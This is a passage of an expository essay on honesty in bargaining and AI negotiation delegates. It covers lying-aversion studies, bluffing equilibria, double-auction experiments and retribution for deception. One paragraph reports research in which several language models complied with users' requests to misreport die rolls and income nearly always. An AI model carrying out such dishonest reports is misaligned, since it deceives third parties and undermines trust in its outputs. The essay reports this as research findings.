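The loophole matters less if people don't like using it. *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms* (Brown, Park and Velez, 2026) cites a review of ninety papers on experiments in which people could earn money by lying without anyone being able to prove it. On average, participants gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying.

Brown and colleagues also tested whether the wording of a question affects honesty. In each round, two participants played workers and privately learned whether they were beginners or experts. A third played the employer and earned more when the workers revealed which they were. In one version, workers typed "I am a beginner" or "I am an expert". In another, they typed "Option A" or "Option B", with the same consequences. Beginners chose the truthful option 20% of the time when the labels were neutral and 65% when the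 alternative was to type a lie.

A delegate's designer could use this by asking buyers to complete "The most this bicycle is worth to me is $___", which is either true or false, instead of "Enter your maximum bid", which invites a shaded number. But the effect would probably be smaller in a bicycle sale. A beginner in the experiment gained nothing directly by lying. The lie helped the other worker, who might return the favor, so beginners had little financial reason to overcome their dislike of lying. The $700 buyer gains $25 or $40 per meeting by lying.

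People also find it easier to lie to machines. In *Honesty in the digital age*, Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche ran two experiments with 848 people and found about three times more cheating when participants dealt with a machine than with a person. Participants flipped coins and won money according to the results they reported. *Cohn* (2022), a summary of this research from the University of Michigan School of Information, reports that 9% cheated when they reported to a person and 22% when they reported to a bot. When participants could choose, likely cheaters were also more inclined to pick the machine. This is a particular problem for honest delegates, since some people may sign up because they find software easier to mislead.

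People might mislead their delegate less if they are told that it will check what they say. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) suggests that people may expect machines to detect false statements better than humans do, in which case machine verification could reduce cheating. A delegate that says it will compare the briefing with past purchases might therefore get more honest answers even if its estimates are poor, at least until people discover this.

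### Asking a machine to cheat

A principal who wants to deceive the other side would normally tell the delegate to do it. An honest delegate refuses, so false briefings will mainly tempt people who would have given that instruction. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) studied how many people that might be. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported, so reporting ten sixes earned 60 cents whatever the die showed.

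When participants reported the rolls themselves, 95% were honest. Three other groups had a simple program report for them. In the first, participants specified what the program should report for each roll, and about 75% told it to be honest. The second group trained the program by choosing one of three sets of examples, and about 50% chose the honest set. The third set a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit", and only about 15% chose full accuracy. In a second experiment, participants could choose whether to delegate, and the results were almost the same among those who did.

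Köbis and colleagues argue that examples and vague goals make cheating easier because people don't have to state it explicitly. The 15% figure needs some care because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so people who set it at random would have been counted as honest about 14% of the time. The main findings held when the researchers compared the size of the reports instead, so the difference isn't just a result of how they counted.

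Typing a false limit is most like setting explicit rules, because the principal has to enter the wrong number personally. A designer who wants honest briefings should therefore ask for a figure rather than offer a slider from "fair deal" to "best price". Even so, a quarter of the people who set explicit rules cheated for a few cents, and a false briefing about a house could be worth thousands of dollars.

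Köbis and colleagues then had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for both a human agent and a language model. Participants said that about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, with no reliable difference between those meant for people and those meant for machines. Across the die-roll task and another about tax, human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. On the die rolls, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with such requests 98% of the time, and Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time.

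The tax task tested whether the results would carry over to something closer to everyday life. Participants earned money, then reported their income and paid 35% of the reported amount to the Red Cross. They wanted machine agents to declare slightly less of their income than human agents, 82.9% compared with 85.0%. The models were more reluctant to cheat in this task, but still carried out about 60% of the requests for full cheating. In both tasks, an explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the user's instructions reduced cheating the most. General reminders about honesty in the developer's instructions were much less effective.

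These models are now old, and a delegate with a verified commitment to honesty would refuse such requests by design. According to *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026), moral AI "changes the feasible actions" open to its user. False briefings make some of the actions it rules out feasible again. Principals may also avoid honest delegates. In a supplementary experiment by Köbis and colleagues, people chose agents based on the agents' past die-roll reports and preferred the dishonest ones. They were more willing to choose a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest person.

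### Instructing an agent to bargain

Die-roll tasks have no opposing negotiator. In *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation*, Mell, Lucas and colleagues (2020) asked 741 people to imagine negotiating over something important, such as a house or a car. One group rated how likely they would be to use various tactics themselves, and the other rated how likely they would be to let an agent they programmed use them. On a scale from 1 ("never") to 7 ("certainly"), deceptive tactics averaged 4.17 for an agent and 3.86 for oneself.

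The gap came mostly from inexperienced negotiators. Experienced negotiators endorsed more deception than novices among people who would negotiate for themselves, but experience made no clear difference among those programming an agent. Gale Lucas, one of the researchers, says in Blumenthal (2020), *When Bots Do the Negotiating*, that novices may be uncomfortable using such techniques themselves but "have no problem programming an agent to do that".

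This is weaker evidence of a taste for lying than it seems. The deception score combined misrepresentation and feigned anger with withholding information, including hiding one's real bottom line, which a delegate may do without lying. Withholding averaged 5.09 and misrepresentation only 3.69, so many of these people might have been content with a delegate that kept their limit private and never lied. When Mell and colleagues repeated the comparison with 173 people, the gap between agent and self was in the same direction but not statistically significant, and the sample was too small to settle the matter.

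Mell and colleagues contrast their results with those of Celso de Melo and colleagues, who found that people treated others more fairly when they programmed an agent than when they acted directly. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), a review, concludes that delegation to machines can encourage generosity in some conditions and dishonesty in others. These findings are compatible, since someone can want a fair division and still be willing to bluff to get it.

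In their last study, Mell and colleagues had 190 people choose tactics for an agent, spend ten minutes dividing 20 items with what they thought was another participant's agent, and then choose again. Some faced a tough agent that demanded nearly everything at first and conceded slowly, while others faced one that made fair offers throughout. None of the agents lied or withheld information. Endorsement of deception fell from 4.30 to 3.99 among people who faced the fair agent and rose from 4.10 to 4.32 among those who faced the tough one. Young (2020), in *We're more willing to use deceptive tactics*, concludes that a brief encounter with a tough bot made people more willing to be underhand, but that rise was small enough to be due to chance. The fall after a fair opponent and the difference between the two groups were more reliable.

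Whether the agent was polite or rude had no clear effect. The tough agents did earn more, though, averaging 36.6 points against 32.0 for the fair ones. An honest delegate that shades its offers heavily may therefore get a better price today but make the other side more willing to deceive the next delegate it meets.

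## What happens when honest and bluffing bargainers cannot be told apart?

Many sales will take place with no proof of who is honest. A delegate may lack an attestation, or its principal may have given it a false limit. The other side then hears the same words from honest parties and bluffers, and can judge their claims only by how common each kind is.

### A rival offer that may not exist

Suppose a buyer who values a bicycle at $100 makes one final offer. A quarter of sellers have an offer from another buyer and won't accept less than $80. The rest will accept as little as $70. Sellers with a rival offer always mention it. Among those without one, bluffers claim to have one and honest sellers don't. The buyer knows what share of sellers are honest, but not which ones.

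When a seller claims to have a rival offer, the buyer can offer $80 and gain $20 for certain. Offering $70 gains $30 if the claim is false and nothing if it is true. Offering $80 is therefore better as long as there are fewer than two false claims for every true one. In every 100 sellers, 25 make true claims, so the buyer can accept up to 50 false ones. Since 75 sellers have no rival offer, at least 25 of them, or a third, must be honest for the buyer to keep offering $80.

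| Share of sellers who are honest | Buyer's offer to a seller who claims a rival | Gain to a bluffer with no rival offer | Gain to an honest seller with no rival offer | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $70 | $0 | $0 | $22.50 |
| 40% | $80 | $10 | $0 | $23.00 |
| 70% | $80 | $10 | $0 | $25.25 |
| 100% | $80 | – | $0 | $27.50 |

When fewer than a third of sellers are honest, the buyer ignores all claims of another offer and offers everyone $70. Bluffers gain nothing, and the buyer fails to buy from any seller who really has another offer. When more than a third are honest, the buyer believes the claims, every sale goes through, and each bluffer earns $10 more than an honest seller in the same position.

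The honest sellers make the claims credible, but they don't share in the gains. Just above the threshold, the extra sales are worth an average of $5 per meeting, and the bluffers get nearly all of it. As honesty becomes more common, the buyer gets more. Sellers with a real rival offer gain nothing either, because the buyer only matches what they could get elsewhere. If the buyer had to share some of the surplus with them, honest sellers would gain from being believed when their claims were true, but they would still trail bluffers whenever they had no rival offer. (A later section covers what this does to the number of honest sellers over time.)

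The threshold depends on how common real rival offers are. If only a tenth of sellers had one, the buyer could tolerate only 20 false claims per 100 sellers, so 78% of the sellers without one would have to be honest. If more than a third had one, the buyer would offer everyone $80 without hearing any claims.

Honest sellers can also avoid making bluffs more believable by always refusing to discuss other offers, whether or not they have any. Then only strategic sellers make claims, three-quarters of those claims are false, and the buyer ignores them. Honest sellers lose nothing here, but the buyer again misses out on buying from sellers who really have other offers. Verification would work better, because the buyer could then believe an honest seller no matter how many bluffers there were.

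### Truthful bidders among strategic ones

In a double auction the parties make sealed offers without talking, so being honest there means bidding one's true value. Possajennikov and Saran describe two effects of having a few truthful bidders among strategic ones. The direct effect is that the truthful bidders make more sales, because they don't shade their offers. The indirect effect is that the strategic bidders change their offers in response.

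Both effects appear in the original bicycle example, where values and costs range from $0 to $1,000. When all sellers are strategic, a strategic buyer who values the bicycle at $700 bids $550 and buys in 45% of meetings. If a quarter of sellers become truthful and the buyer still bids $550, it buys in 47.5% of meetings, because truthful sellers accept that bid if their costs are below $550, while strategic sellers accept it only if their costs are below $450.

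But the buyer can now afford to bid less. An extra dollar on a bid of b wins 1.375 more sales per thousand meetings, and adds 50 cents to the price of the 1.375b − 281.25 sales the buyer would have made anyway. (Strategic sellers contribute 0.75 × 1.5 to the 1.375, because shading squeezes their asks into two-thirds of the range, and truthful sellers contribute 0.25.) The gain and the loss balance when

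1.375 × (700 − b) = (1.375b − 281.25)/2,

which gives a bid of about $535. The buyer then buys in 45.4% of meetings, so its reaction has undone most of the direct effect. This calculation holds the strategic sellers' offers fixed, and they have the same reason to ask for more when some buyers are truthful.

Saran showed that under fixed rules, the net effect of truthful bidders on efficiency can be positive or negative. In the double auction, they can do harm when the ranges of costs and values meet at a single point. For example, suppose costs run from $0 to $500 and values from $500 to $1,000. If everyone is strategic, they can all name $500 and every sale goes through. But if some sellers truthfully ask for less, a buyer who values the bicycle at $501 does better to bid below $500 in the hope of meeting one of them, because buying from a strategic seller gains the buyer only $1. The buyer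 then loses the sale whenever the seller is strategic.

The same thing happens in Possajennikov and Saran's market, where sellers have costs of 10 or 70 and buyers have values of 30 or 90. The efficient equilibrium depends on buyers with a value of 30 bidding 30 to strategic sellers, which gains them nothing. If a quarter of sellers are truthful and both costs are equally common, such a buyer meets a truthful seller with a cost of 10 in one meeting in eight. In that meeting, the buyer pays 20 and gains 10 if it bids 30, but pays 10 and gains 20 if it bids 10. It therefore bids 10, and every strategic seller with a cost of 10 who meets it loses a sale that would have earned 20.

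This equilibrium is fragile because some traders have no incentive to take part in it. Possajennikov and Saran therefore analyzed another market, with costs of 5 or 70 and values of 30 or 95, where everyone can gain. Strategic traders could, for instance, settle on a low price of 29 and a high price of 71. A fully efficient equilibrium still exists in this market as long as truthful bidders make up no more than about 19% of traders.

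### What happened in the laboratory

Possajennikov and Saran tested both markets in 2012 with 272 students at the University of Nottingham. Students played 40 rounds against changing opponents, switched between buying and selling every ten rounds, and earned £14.12 on average. In half the sessions, every opponent was another student. In the other half, students knew they had a 25% chance of facing a computer that always bid its exact value or asked its exact cost. They never learned whether they had faced one.

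If the students had found the efficient equilibrium when playing each other, adding the computers should have reduced the number of sales. The results for the first market were as follows.

| Seller's cost and buyer's value | Sales with no truthful computers | Sales with a quarter of traders truthful | Sales between two students when computers were present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 90 | 85% | 92% | 86% |
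| 70 and 90 | 55% | 68% | 53% |
| 10 and 30 | 44% | 61% | 44% |

The middle column shows how often sales would have happened if truthful bidders had filled a quarter of the places at random. The researchers had to calculate this because the experiment never paired two computers with each other.

Efficiency did not fall, and truthful bidders raised the chance of a sale by nearly 9 percentage points across both markets. Almost all of the increase came from their own sales. The chance of a sale between two students changed by less than half a point, with a margin of error of about 5 points. The largest drop was in the second market, where the chance of a sale between a student seller with a cost of 70 and a student buyer with a value of 95 fell from 62% to 49%. But it stayed at 48% when the cost was 5 and the value was 30, although a sale was worth just as much.

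The predicted harm didn't appear, mainly because there was little efficiency to lose. Even without computers, students missed about half of the sales that were worth 20. Those with the most to gain, such as buyers with a value of 90, shaded their bids by an average of 26 points, and they shaded no more when they knew that a quarter of their opponents were truthful. Truthful bidders still did badly in individual sales. For example, a truthful seller with a cost of 10 who met a buyer with a value of 90 bidding 64 would sell at 37 and gain 27 of the 80 available.

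The students relied mostly on habit. Among those with the most to gain, each extra point they had shaded the last time they were in the same position went with 0.66 points more shading now. When the best reply to the offers they had seen was one point more shading, they added only 0.04 points. A model of people who repeat what worked and drift slowly towards better replies fitted the data better than any equilibrium model that Possajennikov and Saran tried. Strategic bargaining software could calculate its best reply in every round, so it might react to truthful bidders much more strongly than these students did.

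The result also casts doubt on the usual reading of earlier experiments, in which people's offers came close to Chatterjee and Samuelson's equilibrium. Possajennikov and Saran point out that less sophisticated people could produce the same average. Suppose a quarter of buyers expect asks to be completely random and so bid 2V/3, while the rest expect sellers to assume the same about bids and so bid 2V/3 + $111.11. Their average bid is 2V/3 + $83.33, which is the equilibrium bid, although none of them is playing the equilibrium.

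Some students chose to be truthful, offering their exact value or cost in 7% of cases when they had a lot to gain by shading and in 28% when they had little to gain. Among those with little to gain, 36% of choices were truthful when the instructions asked them to report their value or cost, compared with 24% when the instructions asked for a price. The difference in wording wasn't enough to change how many sales took place.

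### Marketplaces that can adjust their rules

A marketplace can use rules other than the double auction's. Saran's earlier result was that a designer can use truthful bidders' gains to pay for more trade between strategic parties, but this requires fitting the rules to the share of truthful bidders. That share matters in the bicycle example because strategic parties make every worthwhile sale only if each gains an average of $166.67 per meeting, as calculated earlier, and the average meeting creates only $166.67 for the two of them combined.

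If half of all traders are truthful and the marketplace leaves the truthful ones nothing, it has to provide $166.67 to an average of one trader per meeting. It can then make every worthwhile sale happen without outside money, provided it can move money between sales. If only a quarter are truthful, it needs an average of $250 per meeting, $83.33 more than it has, so it can pay for only some of the missing sales. A marketplace that overestimated the share of truthful traders would promise more than it could pay.

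The marketplace may be able to identify truthful buyers easily. It could ask, "Do you always report your exact limit?" and charge buyers who say yes their full value. Strategic buyers would say no and get better terms. A truthful bidder that also answers every question truthfully would reveal itself, but a delegate that only avoids lying could decline to answer and offer less than its limit. In this case every extra sale comes at the expense of honest delegates, so more trade is a poor test of whether a marketplace treats them well.

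Naive buyers can have a similar effect. Murooka and Yamashita (2025), in *Optimal Trade Mechanisms with Adverse Selection and Inferential Naïvety*, consider sellers who know the quality of their goods and buyers who don't. Careful buyers infer something about quality from a seller's offer, while naive buyers don't. If all buyers were careful, fear of bad goods could stop trade altogether. With both kinds present, the best menu of offers gets every type of buyer to trade, however serious the quality problem is. Roughly, sellers of poor goods deal with naive buyers, so careful buyers have less reason to fear that the remaining goods are poor.

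### Talking before the auction

Truthful traders have a more favorable effect if the parties can talk before they make their offers. In Saran's model of such talk, described earlier, their presence leads strategic traders to misrepresent themselves less, because a false limit could drive away a truthful counterpart. For example, a buyer who would pay $700 but claims a limit of $350 might lose a deal with a seller who was about to ask for only $400. This risk grows with the number of sellers who believe the buyer's claim.

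Predictability, rather than honesty, may be what matters here. Saran (2007), in *Bargaining with Behavioral Players*, adds people who always say they are keen to trade, whatever their value or cost, and who make Chatterjee and Samuelson's offers if the other side says the same. They aren't honest, since some have little to gain from a sale. Yet as their share grows, strategic traders also trade more often with each other. With enough of these people present, strategic traders trade in more than 28.1% of meetings, which was their maximum when everyone was strategic.

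Face-to-face talk also increased trade in the laboratory. In *Inefficiency in Private Value Bargaining with Naive Players*, an earlier version of their study, Possajennikov and Saran (2018) report sessions in which students could talk before making their offers, with no computers taking part. Efficiency rose, mainly because some pairs told each other their true figures and others agreed on a single price. Bargaining was still not fully efficient, because some students misstated their value or cost and then couldn't agree on a price that would have suited both.

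### Bluffers who wait for a bigger deal

When a buyer and seller deal with each other repeatedly, the buyer can check old claims and stop believing a seller who lied. But a strategic seller can anticipate this and behave honestly for a while. Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) analyzes this problem for people who are unsure of each other's motives and can judge reliability only by conduct. A person becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information, which helps explain why long relationships can work without binding contracts. The theory also identifies when a person gains by exploiting a good reputation.

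The rival-offer example shows how this can happen. Suppose 40% of sellers are honest, each seller deals with the same buyer twice, and the buyer finds out after the first deal whether any claimed offer was real. The amounts in the second deal are ten times as large, so a successful bluff earns $100. A strategic seller with no rival offer could gain $10 by bluffing in the first deal, but the buyer wouldn't believe it in the second. If it tells the truth in the first deal, it has a 75% chance of needing to bluff in the second, which is worth $75 on average, so it waits until then to bluff.

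Every claim in the first deal is then true, which is good for the buyer, but the buyer learns nothing about whom to trust because honest and strategic sellers have equally clean records. Honest sellers still make up 40% of those with clean records. That is more than a third, so the buyer believes their claims in the second deal, and the bluffers each take their $100.

If both deals are instead the same size, waiting is worth only $7.50, so strategic sellers bluff at once and three-quarters of them reveal themselves. Of the sellers who still have clean records, 73% are honest. In this example, waiting pays only if the second deal is more than a third larger than the first. A record of honesty is therefore good evidence about further deals of the same size, but not about a much larger one, such as a house sale after a thousand bicycle sales.

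People can limit this risk by controlling the stakes. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) studies repeated conversations in which one side doesn't know how far its interests conflict with the other's, and one of them decides how much is at stake each time. When the potential conflict is large, the stakes start small and grow. Starting small limits what a bluffer can gain from an early betrayal. But as the two deals show, a sudden jump in the stakes gives a patient bluffer the opportunity it was waiting for.

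### Exaggeration that everyone expects

Claims about a rival offer are either true or false, but many other claims are a matter of degree. *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) considers a speaker, such as a financial analyst recommending shares, who wants listeners to form too high an estimate. Some listeners believe every word, and the rest understand the speaker's motives.

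Suppose a share is worth $50, the analyst wants the market's average estimate to be $2 too high, and 20% of investors are credulous. The analyst says $60. Credulous investors believe it. The others know that analysts add $10, so they subtract it and arrive at $50. The average is 0.2 × $60 + 0.8 × $50 = $52, as the analyst wanted. In general, the exaggeration equals the bias (here $2) divided by the credulous share, so it grows as the audience becomes more sceptical. If only 10% of investors were credulous, the analyst would have to say $70 to get the same average.

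The credulous investors bear the whole cost. Kartik and colleagues argue that this could justify rules that separate a bank's research from its investment business. Such rules would protect credulous investors without affecting careful ones, who can already decode what the analyst says.

The analyst stops at $60 because a higher average would overshoot its target. Someone selling a bicycle usually has no such target and always wants a higher price, so something else has to limit the exaggeration. Kartik and colleagues show that a penalty for lying can limit it if the penalty rises steeply enough with the size of the lie. Speakers then exaggerate even if no listener is credulous, and nobody is deceived. The scale must also extend past the highest honest grade. If sellers grade their bicycles from 1 to 10 and usually add two, then bicycles that deserve 8, 9 or 10 all get a 10, and buyers can't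 tell the best ones apart.

An honest speaker is at a disadvantage in such a market. If an analyst truthfully says that a share is worth $50, careful investors subtract the usual $10 and conclude that it is worth $40. The average estimate across all investors is $42, which is $8 too low. Similarly, if a delegate accurately describes a bicycle as "good", buyers may take this to mean "fair" unless the delegate can show them that it doesn't exaggerate.

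Kartik and colleagues don't include honest analysts, but their example is easy to extend. Suppose half of analysts are honest, investors can't tell which, and all share values are about equally likely. If the other analysts exaggerate by d, careful investors subtract d/2 from every analyst's estimate. A biased analyst then raises investors' average estimate by 0.2d + 0.8 × d/2, or 0.6d. To raise it by $2, the analyst needs to exaggerate by only $3.33 instead of $10. Careful investors now take an honest $50 to mean $48.33, so an honest analyst loses much less from being mistaken for a biased one when many others are honest too.

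## What do experiments with people show about honesty in bargaining?

The gain from a bluff depends on how often people lie and how readily others believe them. In the bicycle sale, a buyer who invents a rival offer gains $13 per meeting if every seller believes it, and nothing if no seller does. Experiments with people give some idea of how often people believe bluffs in real bargaining.

### How reluctant people are to lie

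Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond combined 90 studies with more than 44,000 participants in *Preferences for Truth-Telling* (2019). In a typical study, people roll a die in private and earn more if they report a higher number, so nobody can catch an individual liar. The earlier figure for how much people forgo by not lying comes from this review. The researchers then ran new experiments to compare explanations and concluded that people tell the truth mainly because they want to be honest and want others to see them as honest.

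In a die-roll study, people have no opponent, and only the researcher loses money when they inflate a number. Lundquist, Ellingsen and colleagues (2009), in *The Aversion to Lying*, looked for the same reluctance to lie in bargaining. In their game, a seller knows how skilled she is but the buyer doesn't, and she can send the buyer a written message about it. Some sellers wrote whatever they liked, while others had to choose from ready-made promises of varying strength. The results suggest that people dislike lying, and dislike it more when the lie is bigger or the promise is stronger. Sellers who could write freely lied least, and their bargaining was the most efficient.

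A dislike of big lies protects the other side only partly, because a small lie can bring most of the extra profit that a big one does. When the price was midway between the two reports and the seller was truthful, the $700 buyer's best lie, a limit of $466.67, earned about $41 more per meeting than the truth. If the buyer instead claims a limit of $600, a sale takes place 60% of the time at an average price of $450. The buyer then averages 0.6 × $250, or $150 per meeting, which is $27.50 more than the truth earns. A lie of $100 therefore brings about two-thirds of the gain from a lie of $233.

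People who dislike lying may still shade their offers, even when shading costs them money. *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining* describes experiments in which participants kept shading their bids even though bidding their true value was the best policy whatever the other side did. The researchers raise the possibility of an innate bias towards strategic misrepresentation.

This habit can cost a buyer money if the seller's sealed ask alone sets the price of the bicycle. The buyer's bid then decides only whether there is a sale, so the buyer who values it at $700 should bid $700. If sellers know that buyers bid truthfully, a seller with cost C does best to ask (1,000 + C)/2. The truthful buyer gets the bicycle in 40% of meetings at an average price of $600, for an average gain of $40 per meeting. If the buyer bids $550 out of habit, they get it in only 10% of meetings and their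 average gain drops to $17.50. Software has no such habit unless it comes from the developer or the training data, so a delegate might follow the best policy in a well-designed marketplace more reliably than its principal would.

### When people talk before they make offers

In theory, strategic traders in the bicycle auction realize at most 84% of the possible gains. People who can talk first often do better than such predictions. *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games* (Valley, Thompson and colleagues, 2002) found that talk raised efficiency above the equilibrium level, especially when people met face to face. *Dyadic processes of disclosure and reciprocity in bargaining with communication* (McGinn, Thompson and Bazerman, 2003) reported 98% efficiency in a double auction with talk beforehand.

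Valley and colleagues attribute the improvement to "dyadic strategies", in which the two people agree on a single price that reflects both their valuations. If the buyer's value is $700 and the seller's cost is $400, they might agree on $550 and both write it down. If each expects the other to write $550, neither can gain by writing anything else. A lower bid would lose the buyer the sale, and a higher one would raise the price. Any cheating therefore has to happen in the conversation.

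High efficiency doesn't prove that the conversation was honest. Suppose every buyer of a bicycle understates their value by $40, every seller overstates their cost by $40, and each pair trades midway between the two claims whenever the claims allow it. They miss only the worthwhile sales in which the buyer's true value exceeds the seller's true cost by less than $80. Those are 15% of the worthwhile sales but account for only 2% of the possible gains, so the market is still 98% efficient. It would be just as efficient if sellers were honest and every buyer understated their value by $80, but sellers would get $40 less per bicycle. Efficiency measures traders' combined earnings, so honest traders can do badly in an efficient market.

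Whether people use talk to cooperate or to deceive depends partly on whom they are dealing with. In *Trust and Truth*, Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2009) had anonymous pairs play a prisoner's dilemma and then bargain over an item whose value to each player only that player knew. Being able to talk made bargaining much more efficient when both had cooperated in the first game, but made no significant difference when one of them had defected. Cooperators who met a defector bid more aggressively and lied more about their valuations than cooperators who met another cooperator.

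Some of this could reflect differences between people, since pairs who both cooperate may be unusually honest people who would have bargained well anyway. But that can't easily explain why cooperators lied more to defectors, because the cooperators hadn't chosen their opponents. They acted somewhat like a delegate that discloses its limit only to a counterpart that will do the same, except that they had no verification technology and used the earlier game as their evidence.

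This makes it harder to say how many people are honest. Models that divide a population into honest people and bluffers, as in the example of sellers who may or may not have another offer, treat honesty as a fixed trait. But the same person in the *Trust and Truth* experiment might tell one opponent the truth and lie to the next. An honest delegate could benefit if people see proof of its honesty as a sign of cooperation, but it could lose that benefit if it shades its offers and people see it as another self-interested opponent.

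### What happens when a lie comes to light

*Deception and Retribution in Repeated Ultimatum Bargaining* (Boles, Croson and Murnighan, 2000) studied what people do when they discover they have been deceived. The experiment paired 220 business students. In each round, one student (the proposer) offered the other (the responder) a share of a sum of money. If the responder refused, the proposer got nothing and the responder got a small fallback payment. The sums were $27, $47, $25 and $13, and the fallbacks were between $1 and $5.

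The proposer always knew the sum, and the responder always knew the fallback. In some pairs, each also knew the other's figure. In others, the responder knew only that the sum was between $10 and $50, or the proposer knew only that the fallback was between $1 and $8. The responder could send a message before the offer, and the proposer could send one with it.

Proposers tried to deceive the other side in 60 of 440 rounds, and responders in 61. Of these deceptions, 48 of the proposers' and 23 of the responders' were outright lies, such as naming a false sum. Responders more often misled without stating a false figure, for example by calling a fallback of $2 large. Both sides deceived more when the other side didn't know their figure, so the overall rate of 14% understates how often people tried to deceive when they had a reason to.

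Offers favored the side that kept a figure private. Proposers who knew the responder's fallback offered an average of 41.2% of the sum, while those who didn't know it and would never learn it offered 46.6%. In the $47 round, proposers offered 45% to responders who knew the sum but only 38% or 39% to those who didn't, a difference of about $3. These averages include both people who lied about their figure and people who said nothing, so they don't show how much the lies added. A delegate that never lies could still gain whatever part of the advantage comes from silence.

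After the second round, the researchers told some of the responders how much money there had really been. They then announced two more rounds with the same partner, which the students hadn't expected. The next round was for $25.

| Proposer's conduct in the first two rounds | Did the responder learn the true sums? | Average offer in the third round | Offers accepted | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
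| Deceptive | Yes | 50% | 36% | 11 |
| Not deceptive | Yes | 47% | 77% | 30 |
| Deceptive | No | 45% | 79% | 14 |
| Not deceptive | No | 45% | 82% | 19 |

Responders rejected most offers from exposed deceivers, even though these offers were no worse than anyone else's. Multiplying the average share that proposers kept by the acceptance rate gives an expected third-round payoff of about $4.50 for an exposed deceiver and about $10 for an honest proposer. The difference is bigger than the roughly $3 that proposers gained from the responder's ignorance in the $47 round. But deceivers who weren't exposed did about as well as honest proposers.

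The evidence on exposure comes from only 11 pairs. In that sample, exposure hurt deceivers much more than honest proposers, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The students also told their lies before they knew they would meet the same partner again, so Boles and colleagues measured how people punish a lie rather than how well the threat of punishment prevents one.

Punishing deception cost the victims money. Rejecting half of $25 for a $5 fallback costs the responder $7.50. Responders who learned of a deception averaged $6.45 in the third round, compared with $11.05 for deceived responders who never found out. They didn't recover the money later. Across the whole experiment, people who rejected an offer in the third round earned slightly less in the fourth than those who accepted. Exposed deceivers didn't raise their offers significantly more than unexposed ones,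 and only a handful apologized.

An honest person can thus lose money to a lie and then lose more by rejecting a later offer to punish the liar. A delegate with no desire to punish would accept the $12.50. But if everyone used such delegates, exposed liars would face no penalty in their next deal with the same victim. A developer might therefore want its delegate to refuse deals with known liars as a fixed policy, and to announce this in advance. The threat would deter some lies, and it would be honest because the delegate would be bound to carry it out.

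People often make threats they don't intend to carry out. A responder with a $3 fallback might write, "Offer me at least $20 or I'll refuse," even though they would lose $12 by refusing $15. Croson, Boles and Murnighan (2003), in *Cheap talk in bargaining experiments*, found that such empty threats and lies about private information affected both offers and responses, in the short and long term. This contradicts the view that negotiators discount all messages that don't directly affect payoffs. A delegate that can't bluff about its intentions gives up a tactic that works on people, unless its principal actually binds it to refuse.

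### A lie that makes a greedy offer look fair

An experiment by Gratch and colleagues shows how an honest negotiator can lose by explaining too much. It accompanied the apples-and-oranges example, in which a woman who wants only apples pretends to like all fruit equally. The researchers asked 75 people online to imagine dividing a basket of fruit and showed each of them a scripted conversation with an opponent. In one version, the opponent lied that it wanted the same things as the participant. In another, it truthfully described different tastes, which made clear that both sides could do well. In a third, it asked questions and revealed nothing. All three versions ended with the opponent proposing the same division.

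Participants accepted the liar's offer 88% of the time, the honest opponent's 58%, and the silent opponent's 56%. Although the offers were identical, they rated the fairness of the liar's offer at 3.73 on a five-point scale and the honest opponent's at 2.81. They trusted the liar about as much as the honest opponent.

The honest opponent did badly because it told the truth and then asked for too much. In the apples-and-oranges example, honesty earns each side $20, while the lie earns the woman $30. If people accepted her offers at the same rates as in the experiment, lying would earn her an average of $26.40, and demanding the same division after telling the truth would earn her $17.40. Telling the truth and proposing the equal division could earn her up to $20, depending on how often people accepted. An honest delegate that reveals what it wants should therefore expect to make fairer offers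 too, and one that intends to demand a larger share should reveal less. But saying nothing also had a drawback, since participants were no more willing to accept the offer from the silent opponent than from the honest one.

The participants made one imaginary decision each and couldn't question the opponent, so these percentages probably don't carry over to live bargaining. Lying is also harder when the liar has to discover the other side's preferences. Gratch and colleagues simulated a negotiation over five issues in which the liar questioned a truthful opponent and gave some information in return after each answer. Lying did best when the liar had asked only a few questions or knew the opponent's preferences fully, but honesty sometimes did best in between. A liar who claims too early to want apples, for example, may have to choose between accepting unwanted apples and admitting the lie.

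They also suggest a way to test whether someone is lying about their tastes. If the woman says she likes all fruit equally and asks for the three apples, the man can offer her the oranges and take the apples himself. By her own account, this is just as good for her. But she actually wants only the apples, so refusing the offer would expose her lie. A delegate can make this offer without claiming anything, and it works against both people and software.

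### How people divide money with an AI agent

People may also treat an honest delegate differently just because it is a machine. In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) tested this with 78 participants, mostly students, at the University of Osaka. In each of ten rounds, two parties divided 100 points. The first made an offer. If the second refused, it made a counteroffer, and if the first refused that, it made a final offer. With each offer after the first, a point fell to 60% of its previous value for the first party and 40% for the second. Each participant earned 40 yen per point from one randomly chosen round.

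If both parties cared only about money, the first would offer the second 16 of the 100 points. In the last stage, the first party could take all 100 points, which would be worth 36 to it after two delays. At the second stage, the second party would therefore have to offer it 60 points, since 60% of 60 is 36. The second party would keep 40 points, worth 16 to it after one delay, so it should accept 16 points at the start.

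One group of 26 people bargained with each other. A second group bargained with an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and the researchers told them that the agent's points would affect nobody's pay. The third group bargained with the same agent but knew there was a 50% chance that their pay would be what one of these agents had earned from someone else. They could work out that anything they gave the agent might go to another participant.

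| | Facing a person | Facing the AI agent | Facing the AI agent when its earnings might go to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average opening offer by participants | 41.7 points | 38.2 points | 38.3 points |
| Equal splits among their 130 opening offers | 27 | 9 | 11 |
| Share of opening offers below 50 points that participants accepted | 85% | 86% | 98% |
| Bargaining that ended without agreement | 8% | 2% | 0% |

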